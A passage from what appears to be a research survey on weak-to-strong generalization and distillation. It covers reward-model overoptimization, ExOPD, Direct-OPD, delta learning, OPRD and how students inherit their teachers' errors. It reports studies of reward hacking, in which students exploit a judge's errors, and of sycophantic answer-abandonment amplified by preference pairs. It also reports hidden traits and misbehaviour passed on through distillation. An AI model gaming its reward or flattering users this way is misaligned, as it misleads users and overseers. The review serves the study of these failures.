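Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its preferences as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels, then used them to judge a student with 1.2 billion parameters. As the student optimised a smaller model's score, its true score first rose and then fell.

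For the simplest method, best-of-n sampling, the student writes n answers and the judge picks the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues found that the true score, measured from a starting point of zero, follows

R = d · (a − b · d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the student's original ones, and a and b depend on the judge. The score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to zero at twice that distance. If a were 1 and b were 0.2, the peak would come at a divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to picking from about 1,400 answers. Picking from two, as in the earlier example, gives a divergence of only 0.19. For reinforcement learning the fitted curve is d · (a − b · log d), with its own values of a and b, and it also rises and then falls.

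Random errors in the reward can't explain the fall alone. Suppose the reward is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution with the same variance. Each extra point of reward then brings, on average, half a point of true quality, so quality rises more slowly than the reward but doesn't fall. For quality to fall, the judge must make another kind of error, such as consistently overrating certain unusual answers, which the student then learns to produce. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) derives overoptimization for reward models fitted to a limited number of comparisons, in the extreme case where the student always gives the answer with the highest estimated reward.

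The problem could be worse with AI feedback than in these experiments, because a weak supervisor adds labeling mistakes. Gao and colleagues trained their judges on labels that were correct by definition.

But overoptimization doesn't bring back the limit on imitation, because the true score rises before it falls, and its peak need not match the quality of the judge's own writing. The peak was higher with larger judges and with judges trained on more comparisons, although judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A student with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one but peaked at almost the same divergence, so the stronger student didn't exploit the judge's errors any sooner.

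Developers can also keep the judge up to date. A reward model learns from the student's early answers, so it becomes less reliable as the student changes. Lee and colleagues avoided this by having the language model score each new answer directly from 1 to 10. People preferred the resulting student's summaries to those of a student trained through a reward model in 60% of comparisons, although part of this preference may be because direct scoring also avoids errors made in training the reward model.

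The other remedy is to stop strengthening selection when true quality peaks. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as selection becomes stronger, so if quality rises and then falls, it won't recover. Raising β doesn't automatically stop training at the peak. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty only made training settle earlier, much like stopping it early. To know when to stop, the developer needs a measure of quality that doesn't come from the judge, such as a small set of human ratings.

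## The case for learning from the difference between models

The methods described so far use only the supervisor's current version. Developers often have an earlier version too, from before its last stage of training, and comparing the two shows what that stage changed. A student can learn from this change instead of copying the supervisor's final behaviour. It may then go further in the same direction than the supervisor did, or add the change to its own abilities where these were already better than the supervisor's.

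### Going past the teacher

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, start from on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and training reduces the reverse KL divergence. For a student π and a teacher T, this means maximising

−KL(π ‖ T) = E[ log T(y) − log π(y) ],

where E is the average over the student's own answers y. Now take a third model, the reference model π₀, and both add and subtract log π₀(y):

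−KL(π ‖ T) = E[ log( T(y) / π₀(y) ) ] − KL(π ‖ π₀).

This is the reinforcement learning objective from the previous section, with log(T/π₀) as the reward and β equal to 1. The reward is positive for answers the teacher gives more often than the reference model does, and negative for answers the teacher gives less often. So far the choice of reference model makes no difference, because π₀ cancels out.

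It starts to matter when Yang and colleagues multiply the reward by a factor λ. The best student is then

π(y) = π₀(y) · ( T(y) / π₀(y) )^λ / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. At λ = 0 the student stays at the reference model, and at λ = 1 it copies the teacher. Above 1 the target lies beyond the teacher, so the cross-entropy argument for a limit no longer applies. Yang and colleagues call this version ExOPD.

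Suppose a question has two possible answers, and training raised the teacher's probability of the right one from 0.20 to 0.50. The odds rose from 1:4 to 1:1, a factor of 4. With λ at 1.25, the factor becomes 4^1.25, or about 5.7, so the student's odds are 1.41:1, a probability of 0.59. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so if training had instead raised the wrong answer's probability from 0.20 to 0.50, the student would give that answer a probability of 0.59.

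ExOPD is closely related to lowering the sampling temperature. If the reference model gives every answer the same probability, the formula reduces to sampling from the teacher at temperature 1/λ. Lowering the temperature makes the teacher's most likely answers even more likely, whereas ExOPD amplifies the changes that training made to the teacher's probabilities.

For their main test, Yang and colleagues took a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and trained one copy on mathematics and another on programming. They used reinforcement learning with a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct. These copies were the teachers, and the original model was both the student and the reference. The distillation itself used no verifier, so the student benefited from one only through its teachers' probabilities. The scores are averages, in per cent, over four mathematics competitions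 and three programming tests:

| Model | Maths, one teacher | Code, one teacher | Maths, both teachers | Code, both teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.4 | 52.4 | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher for that subject | 46.0 | 61.2 | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 46.5 | 60.8 | 46.4 | 60.6 |
| ExOPD, λ = 1.25 | 48.0 | 62.1 | 47.7 | 62.0 |

Ordinary distillation brought the student to about its teachers' level, as expected from the imitation argument. With ExOPD, it scored 0.8 to 2.0 points higher, and a single student outperformed each specialist in its own subject.

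The teachers might have stopped training too soon. To check this, Yang and colleagues gave the mathematics teacher another 100 steps of reinforcement learning, which raised its score to 46.9. ExOPD reached 48.0 in 50 steps. There are two reasons to be cautious about such a small lead. They picked λ = 1.25 after seeing results on these same tests, although they tried only one other value above 1. They also sampled every model at a temperature of 1, and the teacher might have closed some of the gap at a lower temperature.

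The other value, 1.5, could make training unstable and lower the scores. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student then exploits tokens with extreme ratios, which would be the same overoptimization problem with the ratio in place of a judge's score. Suppose the teacher's training raised a strange token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, a factor of 100. Before rescaling, the student's target for that token is about 0.03 at λ = 1.25 and 0.10 at λ = 1.5, although the teacher uses it only 1% of the time.

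ExOPD also doesn't make up for a student that is too small. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher that scored 59.7 in mathematics, the 4-billion-parameter student reached 42.6 with ordinary distillation and 45.3 with ExOPD. When teacher and student differ in size, the ratio between them reflects both what training changed and what the larger model could do anyway. In a separate test with a smaller teacher, using that teacher's earlier version as the reference improved the results further.

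### Adding a weak model's change to a stronger student

If the change matters more than the teacher's final ability, the teacher can be weaker than the student. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, run reinforcement learning on a small model, where it is cheap, and use the change to train a larger one. With S for the student before training, and T₀ and T for the small model before and after its own, the target of their method, Direct-OPD, is

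π(y) = S(y) · ( T(y) / T₀(y) )^λ / Z.

In the earlier example, training multiplied the small model's odds of a right answer by 4. If the student already gives the right answer 60% of the time and λ is 1, the same factor raises this to 86%. Copying the small model would instead lower it to 50%.

Feng and colleagues observed both effects. Reinforcement learning had raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 28.5% to 51.3%. A 7-billion-parameter student started at 56.7%. Ordinary on-policy distillation from the small model lowered the student's score to about 50%, while Direct-OPD raised it to 63.1%. Direct-OPD also raised Qwen3-4B's score from 72.5% to 77.6%.

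A third student, Qwen3-1.7B, is the best evidence that a student can outperform its supervisor this way. It started at 48.3%, below the small model, and finished at 58.3%, 7 points above it. No verifier graded these students' answers during training, but one had graded the small model's answers, and the change in the small model's probabilities passed some of that information on to the students.

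The method also uses less compute than training the large model directly. In one comparison, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took about 320 hours on 32 GPUs for the large 7-billion-parameter model and 160 hours for the small one, while the transfer added about 4 hours on 8 GPUs. For the same number of steps, training the small model and transferring its change also produced a better large model than direct training did.

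The ratio is a poor guide when the student writes text to which both versions of the small model assign very low probability. Feng and colleagues think this happens more often late in long answers. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B on only the first 2,000 tokens of its answers, it scored 48.8% on two years of AIME problems, compared with 45.6% when they trained it on 6,000 tokens.

### Learning from a weak model and a weaker one

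The two models don't have to be versions of the same one. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) pair answers from a small model with answers from an even smaller one, and use DPO to train a student to prefer the larger model's answers. They hypothesize that the gap in quality between the two answers, the "delta", can improve a student that already writes better than both models.

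Preference training on answers from a stronger and a weaker model is closely related to the methods above. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out that if one model, C, writes all the preferred answers and another, R, writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is log(C/R). The weaker model, R, takes the place that the supervisor's earlier version has in the methods above.

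A toy experiment shows how the student can go beyond both examples in a pair. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. After fine-tuning on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After training to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. It had learned to write more headings, but the pairs contained no information about how many were enough. Reversing the preference reduced the average to 1.1.

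For a realistic test, Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a model with 8 billion parameters, and averaged its scores on 11 benchmarks:

| Training pairs | Score of the model that wrote the preferred answers | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion over 0.5 billion | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion over 1 billion | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion over 1.5 billion | 57.5 | 63.4 |
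| Original Tülu 3 pairs, from stronger models and a GPT-4o judge | – | 63.0 |

In the best case, the supervisor was initially slightly stronger than the student, scoring 57.5 against 57.2. After training, the student finished 5.9 points above the supervisor and matched the same model trained on far more expensive data. In the two table rows above this one, the student was already better than both supervisors and still improved.

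In a preliminary experiment with answers from older, weaker models, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama on the preferred answers lowered its score from 63.9 to 56.1. Training it instead on pairs of preferred and rejected answers raised its score from 63.9 to 64.5.

This method works without a verifier or a judge, using only the developer's knowledge that the larger model in a family usually writes better answers. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the resulting labels. The student's earlier fine-tuning had included answers from people and from stronger models, so some of the gain may come from bringing out ability it already had.

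Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a linear classifier, where a perfect model's weights point in some direction θ*. Let c, r and s be the cosines of the angles between θ* and the weights of the better supervisor, the weaker one and the student. Training on the pairs moves the student along the difference between the two supervisors' weights, scaled to equal length. This difference points towards θ* by an amount c − r, which is positive however bad both supervisors are. Errors that the supervisors share cancel out. The student improves at first if

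(c − r) · (1 − s²) > s · (overlap between the student's errors and the supervisors' remaining errors).

With many dimensions, two unrelated errors are almost at right angles, so the overlap is usually small. For a student that is right 80% of the time and supervisors that are right 70% and 60% of the time, the theorem guarantees that at least 90% of randomly chosen supervisor pairs help the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. But language models are not randomly chosen. If the student and the better supervisor share a mistake that the weaker supervisor doesn't make, training on the pairs reinforces that mistake.

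### When the difference misleads

Developers have used delta learning in released models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models that went through preference training between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to Blank and colleagues, the data for the 7-billion-parameter version included 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3-32B's answer was labeled as better than Qwen3-0.6B's, and another 125,000 pairs ranked by GPT-4.1. Olmo 3 shows that the method is practical, but it doesn't show that weak supervisors are enough, because Qwen3-32B is much larger than the student.

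The same pairs also amplified an unwanted behavior. Larger models abandon a correct answer more often than smaller ones when a user objects, and students trained only on the Qwen3 pairs did this 35% of the time, up from 12%. Reversing the labels reduced the rate to 0.6%.

Style is another difference that the student can learn in place of quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, consider a feature such as bullet points, which model C uses in a share p of its answers and model R in a share q. Someone who looked only at this feature could identify the preferred answer with accuracy

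1/2 + |p − q| / 2.

If C uses bullet points in 90% of its answers and R in 50%, that is 70%, and collecting more pairs doesn't lower it. In their experiments, a student with 1 billion parameters gained an average of 4.8 points from pairs that a judge had chosen from many models' answers, but lost 0.1 points with pairs from just two models. Using more models without a judge recovered part of the loss for most students. These results conflict with Geng and colleagues' finding that two models were enough, perhaps because the students and pairs differed.

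The evidence on reasoning is also mixed. In *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), preference training on a weak model's answers improved a student about as much as training on DeepSeek-R1's, while fine-tuning on the weak model's answers made the student worse. But *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that both answers were wrong in most pairs in its data. When exactly one answer to a reasoning problem was right, it came from the larger model only about 66% of the time. One pair of search models, with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters, did not improve a stronger student.

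### Letting a verifier choose the direction

A developer with a verifier can check whether the supervisor's change is an improvement. On-Policy Reverse Distillation (OPRD) trains the student by reinforcement learning with a verifier and uses a weak teacher only to adjust the size of each update (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026, *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*).

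The student writes several answers to each problem, and the verifier marks them. An ordinary method called GRPO then makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely. At each position in the text this gives an update g, a list of numbers that specifies how far to raise or lower each token. OPRD also compares the teacher's probabilities at that position before and after its own reinforcement learning. It scales this change to a length of 1, which gives a direction d, and replaces g with

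g′ = g + 0.5 · (d · g) · d.

The part of the update that lies along d grows by half, and the rest stays the same. For example, an update of 4 along d and 3 at right angles to it becomes 6 along d and still 3 at right angles. If g is zero, g′ is zero too, so the teacher can't change the student without the verifier.

Reversing the sign of d changes nothing because d appears twice in the formula. The teacher's change therefore only determines which token choices to emphasise, and the verifier's scores determine the direction of each update. The sign matters only early in training, when Park and colleagues strengthen updates less if they go against the teacher's change. Unlike in ExOPD, a harmful change doesn't pull the student towards itself.

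Park and colleagues trained students with 8 billion parameters using teachers with 4 billion. The scores are averages, in per cent, over four mathematics tests and four kinds of puzzle:

| Model | Source of the training signal | Maths | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | – | 38.7 | 44.7 |
| Student before training | – | 26.0 | 5.0 |
| GRPO | Verifier | 39.4 | 41.8 |
| On-policy distillation | Teacher | 39.4 | 42.8 |
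| KDRL | Verifier, plus a penalty for differing from the teacher | 44.0 | 44.4 |
| OPRD | Verifier, with updates rescaled by the teacher's change | 51.9 | 55.2 |

Each trained student's figure is an average of its scores at five points during training, so faster learning raises it. OPRD reached the teacher's level with 33% to 67% fewer updates than GRPO. On-policy distillation also improved quickly but levelled off near the teacher's score, which is further evidence that copying has a limit even for a pretrained student.

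Training with the verifier alone took the student past its teacher in mathematics, so the teacher doesn't account for all of OPRD's lead over it. A fairer estimate of the teacher's contribution is OPRD's lead over GRPO, which is 12.5 points in mathematics and 13.4 on the puzzles. Much of that lead comes from faster learning, but on one puzzle every strength of guidance that Park and colleagues tried also gave a higher final score than GRPO. The saving in updates doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher, which matters less if the developer already has a teacher.

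A weak teacher can still help. One that solved only 29% of a set of logic puzzles helped a student reach about 88%. OPRD also worked with four specialist teachers, one for each kind of puzzle. A single student trained on a mixture of the four kinds averaged 58.8% during training and beat each specialist on its own kind of puzzle, while GRPO on the same mixture averaged 47.7%.

OPRD fails when the verifier gives no signal. In one test, nearly all the answers from a 1.7-billion-parameter student were invalid and got the same score, so there was usually no update to rescale. The student stayed below 20%, while ordinary distillation reached 40.5%.

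Learning from the difference can also magnify a change that has little to do with skill. On a puzzle called Color Cube, training had greatly shortened the teacher's answers, and the student learned to write short answers too and got stuck at 52.5%. With the teacher's change measured from a later point, after most of the shortening, the student reached 89.5%.

### Comparing the methods

Park and colleagues also compared OPRD with other recent ways to use a weak teacher, on one mathematics test and two kinds of puzzle. W2S-OPD adds the weak model's change to the student's original probabilities and trains the student to copy the result. W2SR-P fine-tunes the student on the teacher's correct solutions, and S2L-PO mixes the teacher's answers with the student's during reinforcement learning. The teacher scored 44.0%, and the students' scores are again averages over training:

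| Method | Use of a verifier in training the student | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-OPD | None | 37.8 |
| On-policy distillation | None | 45.7 |
| W2S-OPD | None | 49.2 |
| W2SR-P | To discard the teacher's wrong solutions | 48.6 |
| GRPO, no teacher | To mark answers | 45.4 |
| S2L-PO | To mark answers | 54.2 |
| OPRD | To mark answers | 60.8 |

The two best methods combine a teacher with a verifier that grades answers, so their students do more than imitate. W2S-OPD is more relevant to Xiao and Zhu's question, because its students beat the teacher on all three tests without a verifier of their own. Direct-OPD did much worse in Park and colleagues' experiments than in Feng and colleagues'. Park and colleagues used the settings from the original papers, and note that both Direct-OPD and W2S-OPD are sensitive to how strongly the student follows the change.

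Another approach leaves the student unchanged. In *Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a weak model is trained by reinforcement learning to take turns with a frozen copy of itself in writing a line of reasoning. A stronger model then replaces the copy. On a set of visual puzzles, this raised the accuracy of Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model, from 78.1% to 81.6%. The gain depends on running both models every time, so it doesn't show a student learning to outperform its supervisor.

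Like AI feedback, ExOPD and Direct-OPD can't teach a student to give an answer it starts with no chance of giving. Ordinary on-policy distillation seems to have a similar limit in practice. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 1.7 billion parameters up to 1,024 attempts at each problem, before and after distillation from several teachers. The distilled versions solved more problems within 64 attempts, but the original model caught up when given enough attempts. Distillation had made right answers more frequent without making new problems solvable. The ExOPD and Direct-OPD studies don't test whether learning from the difference between models does any better, since they report average accuracy and not what the student could already solve with many attempts.

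## Which of the supervisors' errors and habits the student copies

A student that imitates its supervisor can outperform it only by not copying some of its mistakes. The earlier accounts differ on which ones. Averaging removes random mistakes but keeps those that supervisors share, while a pretrained student may also drop consistent mistakes that don't fit its own representation. When researchers planted a known mistake in supervisors, whether students copied it depended mostly on the direction of the KL divergence, which plays no part in either account.

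### Teachers that end a list too early

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, chose a mistake that was easy to count: ending a list one item early. A model was given eight items, such as products or customer reviews, and had to list a score for each. The researchers fine-tuned the teachers on data in which 20% of the lists stopped after the seventh item, and the teachers then stopped early in 19% to 22% of their own answers. Before distillation, the students stopped early at most once in 808 answers.

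In the on-policy distillation that followed, some students trained with reverse KL, the usual choice. Others trained with forward KL, which here meant moving the student, at each position in its own list, towards a token drawn from the teacher's distribution. Everything else was the same, including the length of training, 42 steps. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned students on lists written by the teacher, for 71 steps. The last three columns show how much the share of lists that stopped early rose, in percentage points:

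| Student | Teacher's error rate | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Fine-tuning on the teacher's lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 19.4% | under 0.05 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 21.8% | 0 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion | 22.0% | under 0.05 | 19.7 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 22.0% | 0 | 16.4 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 22.0% | −0.1 | 14.8 | 22.6 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 20.8% | 0 | 23.4 | 20.0 |

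Other planted mistakes, such as repeating an item or putting a wrong number in a database query, showed the same difference between forward and reverse KL. When the teacher stopped early in 78% of its answers, training with forward KL raised the student's rate of stopping early by 63 percentage points, while training with reverse KL still didn't raise it.

The students trained with reverse KL learned to score items more like their teachers, and did so faster than under forward KL. They did not pick up the teachers' habit of stopping early. A student needs to learn selectively in this way to outperform its teacher. But these students did not stop early before distillation either, so distillation preserved an advantage they already had.

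Students trained with forward KL didn't copy everything either. One teacher added a fixed sentence after 14% of its database queries. Its students kept writing after 25% of theirs, but none of them wrote the teacher's sentence. They had learned to continue but not what to write next, because a student is trained on the later words only after it has written the first wrong token itself.

### Why rare mistakes spread slowly

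With perfect training, the student would copy the mistake under either direction of the KL divergence. The difference lies in how fast it gets there. Let p be the student's probability of stopping early and q the teacher's. In a simplified model, one training step changes the student's log-odds of stopping early in proportion to

reverse KL: p · (1 − p) · ( logit q − logit p ),

forward KL: q − p,

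where logit p is log( p / (1 − p) ). If q is 0.2 and p is 0.0007, the two values are about 0.004 and 0.2, so forward KL pushes the student towards the mistake almost 50 times as hard. In ordinary reverse-KL training, the teacher grades only the tokens that the student writes, and this student would stop early about once in 1,400 lists.

The student's failure to sample the mistake explains only part of this result. Li and colleagues ran a version of reverse KL that includes every token in the vocabulary at each position, whether or not the student wrote it. The Qwen3 students still stopped early in only 2 of 4,000 answers, because the formula still multiplies each token's term by p.

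To test this explanation, the researchers changed the training only at the decision after the seventh item. They enlarged the reverse-KL update there to the size it would have had under forward KL, without changing its direction. The Qwen3 students then stopped early in 20% of their answers and the Llama students in 24%. Merely tripling the update raised the Qwen3 rate to 7%. In the opposite test, they shrank the forward-KL update at that point to the size of the reverse-KL one. This cut the Qwen3 rate from 17% to 9% and eliminated the mistake in the Llama students.

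This is strong evidence that the size of the update at one decision produces the contrast. However, the formula predicts timing poorly. It predicts that no student would pick up the mistake even in a run five times as long, but some students did.

### When reverse KL passes mistakes on

Over 210 steps, three of eight Qwen3 runs picked up the mistake and ended close to the teacher's rate. The other five never exceeded one short list in 800. On the same task, two of eight Olmo 3 runs and one of 24 Llama runs picked it up. Reverse KL therefore delays the student's learning of a rare mistake but does not reliably prevent it.

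The delay also disappears if the student already makes the mistake occasionally. Li and colleagues prepared Qwen3 students that already stopped early at different rates before distillation began. Starting from 0.05%, the rate rose by 1 percentage point in 42 steps, but from 0.11% it rose by nearly 12 points, and from 1.3% by nearly 20. For a second pair of models, the threshold was between 0.09% and 0.33%. A developer would therefore have to check thousands of a student's answers to know whether it was above the threshold.

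A student can also learn a teacher's rare mistake along with a correction the teacher makes often. One student often ran past the end of the list, and its teacher corrected this by favouring the token that closes the list. The student then began to close lists too early in 9% of its answers. A teacher without the planted mistake corrected the overrun just as completely, and its student almost never closed lists early.

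ExOPD, the method that pushes a student beyond its teacher, magnifies the mistakes that ordinary reverse KL already passes on. With λ at 1.40, the error rate of the student that had started at 1.3% rose by 48 points, to more than twice its teacher's. The error rate of the student that had run past the end of its lists rose to 95%. When ordinary reverse KL had not passed on a mistake, the higher λ almost never did either.

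In a longer mathematics run, with about 57 times as much training, students picked up most of their teacher's habits of phrasing. Even for phrases that had never appeared in 1,024 of a student's earlier answers, the student closed a median of 97% of the gap with its teacher. These phrases mostly combine words the student already used, so they may be easier to acquire than a planted mistake. Still, the protection seen in 42 steps may not last through a full training run.

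A developer could miss an inherited mistake. If the student stops early 20% of the time, it continues correctly the other 80%, so a test that always takes the most likely token may show nothing wrong. On Qwen3, such tests found nearly all the lists valid even though the students were making the mistake at the teacher's rate. Users who always took the most likely token would also avoid most of the mistakes, for the same reason that a low sampling temperature helps in the voting account, but users who sampled at a normal temperature would still see them.

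### When more imitation hurts

If a student benefits from copying incompletely, more training on the supervisor's output can make it worse. Busbridge and colleagues, whose larger students first beat their teacher and later fell back to its level, fitted a formula to almost 700 results from distillation:

L_S = L_T + G · ( A / N^α + B / D^β )^γ.

L_S and L_T are the student's and teacher's losses on new text, N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens the student learned from. G is a positive factor that depends on how strong the teacher is compared with the student, and the other letters are positive constants. As N and D grow, the second term shrinks towards zero and the student's loss approaches the teacher's.

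The formula can't describe a student that beats its teacher, because its second term is always positive. Some of the students did beat their teachers, but probably by small margins, since the formula fits the measured losses to within about 1%. The formula does describe the capacity gap, in which improving the teacher beyond some point makes the student worse. A better teacher has a lower L_T but a higher G, because it is harder for the student to match. This can hurt a small student that copies poorly, while a large student can copy its teacher so closely that it reproduces the teacher's errors.

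There are two theoretical explanations for why a large student does best partway through training. The first comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which studies two-layer networks where the bottom layer is random and fixed, and training changes only the top layer. The student has many more units than the teacher and trains only on the teacher's labels, yet it can outperform the teacher if training stops early enough.

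An invented example shows how. Suppose the truth is a pattern of size 1. The teacher has learned it exactly but has added an unrelated error of size 0.5, so its squared error is 0.25. The student starts from zero and learns the pattern ten times as fast as the error:

| Training time | Share of the pattern learned | Share of the error copied | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 5% | 0.37 |
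| 3 | 95% | 26% | 0.02 |
| 30 | 100% | 95% | 0.23 |

The student performs worse than its teacher early in training, much better midway through, and only slightly better at the end. Its agreement with the teacher rises throughout, so developers can't use agreement to decide when to stop training.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) shows when this window exists. At best, the student's error is roughly the square of the teacher's, so if the teacher's error is 0.01, the student's is about 0.0001. But different parts of a task may need different stopping times, in which case no single time gives the full gain. If the teacher's network is too small to learn some part of the task, stopping early reduces the error by a constant factor at most, because the student can't recover that part. Medvedev and colleagues prove a related limit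 for a much broader class of models, including students with better, pretrained features. In these models, a student can't learn to give nearly perfect answers from a teacher that is barely better than chance.

The other explanation is that the student sees a limited number of examples. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a linear student of the same kind as its teacher, trained by the same rule. Without early stopping, the student trains until it fits m of the teacher's labels perfectly. When m is smaller than the number of parameters, many solutions fit, and the training rule picks the one with the smallest coefficients. This solution reproduces only the part of the teacher that shows up in those m examples.

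The part of the teacher's output that the student fails to learn may be mostly truth or mostly error. If the inputs vary strongly in a few directions, a moderate number of examples can teach the student the truth along those directions without much of the teacher's noise in the others. With too few examples the student misses the truth as well, and with too many it picks up the noise. Zeinalpour and Najafi calculate the values of m, the number of examples, for which the student outperforms the teacher. Depending on the noise and the inputs, these values can form one interval, two separate intervals, or the whole range below the number of parameters.

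The theory also covers a student with more features than its teacher. In that case, either a limited number of examples or a limited number of features can keep the student from copying the teacher's error. When the number of features is the limiting factor, extra examples help, so even in this theory the advice to stop at a moderate amount of data doesn't apply to every student.

Busbridge and colleagues' results match the upper end of this range, but their experiments didn't test the mechanism. Both explanations also come from models far simpler than a language model.

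### Supervisors with different mistakes

A student can correct a mistake more easily if it wouldn't have made that mistake itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* tests whether this predicts how much a student gains. Its measure of similarity between two models is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. By chance, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would share a wrong answer on another 1.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is about 0.42. A value of 0 means that they agree no more than chance predicts, and the measure can also use the models' probabilities instead of their final answers.

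Across the 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks described earlier, students improved more when they were less similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this reflects the gap in accuracy between the two models. With that gap held constant, the correlation weakened to −0.35, so similarity explains only about 12% of the remaining variation. Improvement here is measured from the student's own starting score, not from the supervisor's score.

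To trace where the student's answers came from, Goel and colleagues compared it with the same model trained on correct labels. When that model was right and the supervisor was wrong, the student was right 72% of the time, so it avoided most of the supervisor's correctable mistakes. When the supervisor was right and the model trained on correct labels was wrong, the student was right 42% of the time. They attribute this 42% to knowledge passed on by the supervisor, but some of it may be luck, since a second training run on correct labels would also change some answers.

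On the questions used for training, the student was about equally accurate in both groups. On new questions, it relied more often on what it had known before. This helps when the supervisor was wrong, but the student also misses some of what the supervisor could have taught it.

Supervisors that make different mistakes may be getting harder to find. Among 130 models from a public leaderboard, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. These models date from early 2025 or before, but *The Oracle's Fingerprint* also reports a high correlation between forecasting errors. Shared mistakes are a particular problem for a student trained with reverse KL, because it most quickly picks up the mistakes it already makes occasionally.

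AI feedback can also pass on a supervisor's errors, because AI judges favour models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B mark written answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%. Across nine judges, the preference for similar models remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A student rewarded by such a judge could earn a higher score by sharing the judge's mistakes.

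### Lost nuances and hidden traits

Xiao and Zhu originally doubted that an imitator would pick up the finer points of its supervisor's behaviour. The mechanism in *ErrOPD* gives this doubt some support. If reverse KL is slow to pass on a rare mistake, it should also be slow to pass on a rare skill, such as noticing an unusual exception, but Li and colleagues tested only mistakes. Busbridge and colleagues found that forward KL consistently produced better students than reverse KL. Their students started from scratch, so reverse KL would be expected to do worse if it is slow to teach new behaviour.

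Students can also fail to copy their teacher's uncertainty. When Busbridge and colleagues trained small students on the teacher's full probabilities, the students' confidence closely matched how often they were right. Students trained only on the teacher's most likely next token became overconfident, and training them on more text made this worse.

A student may also absorb traits that nobody meant to teach it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. They instructed a teacher model to love cats, had it generate sequences of numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything else. A student fine-tuned on the numbers then named cats as its favourite animal more often than before. The effect occurs mainly when teacher and student start from the same model, which suggests that the numbers carry a pattern specific to that model rather than a general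 message about cats.

The effect depends on how the student is fine-tuned. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) reproduced it with open models, using 10,000 number sequences per experiment. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original parameters unchanged and learning a small correction to them. Its rank sets how complex the correction can be. Traits passed to the student most strongly at intermediate ranks, and not at all when the researchers fine-tuned the whole model.

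How strongly the student picked up the trait also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. Before training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. Afterward, it mentioned them in 50% of answers when tested with the same system prompt as in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt. When another system prompt was used for both training and testing, the figure reached 98%. Preferences for some animals transferred weakly or not at all, and Llama 3.1 showed no effect.

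Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour, which makes it less likely that every distilled model inherits its teacher's traits. But the effect was strongest with LoRA and with the same system prompt in training and use, and many developers work this way. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in GPT-4.1 models, using a fine-tuning service whose details OpenAI doesn't publish.

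Reverse KL may give little protection here. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Askin and colleagues in which reverse-KL on-policy distillation passed on hidden misbehaviour more strongly than ordinary fine-tuning did. This may be compatible with the seemingly contradictory results with the shortened lists, because a broad trait can affect many choices the student makes all the time, whereas stopping after the seventh item is a choice it almost never makes. If so, the student could miss a rare, useful detail of its teacher's behaviour and still pick up a general tendency that no single answer reveals.

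### Filtering out the supervisor's mistakes

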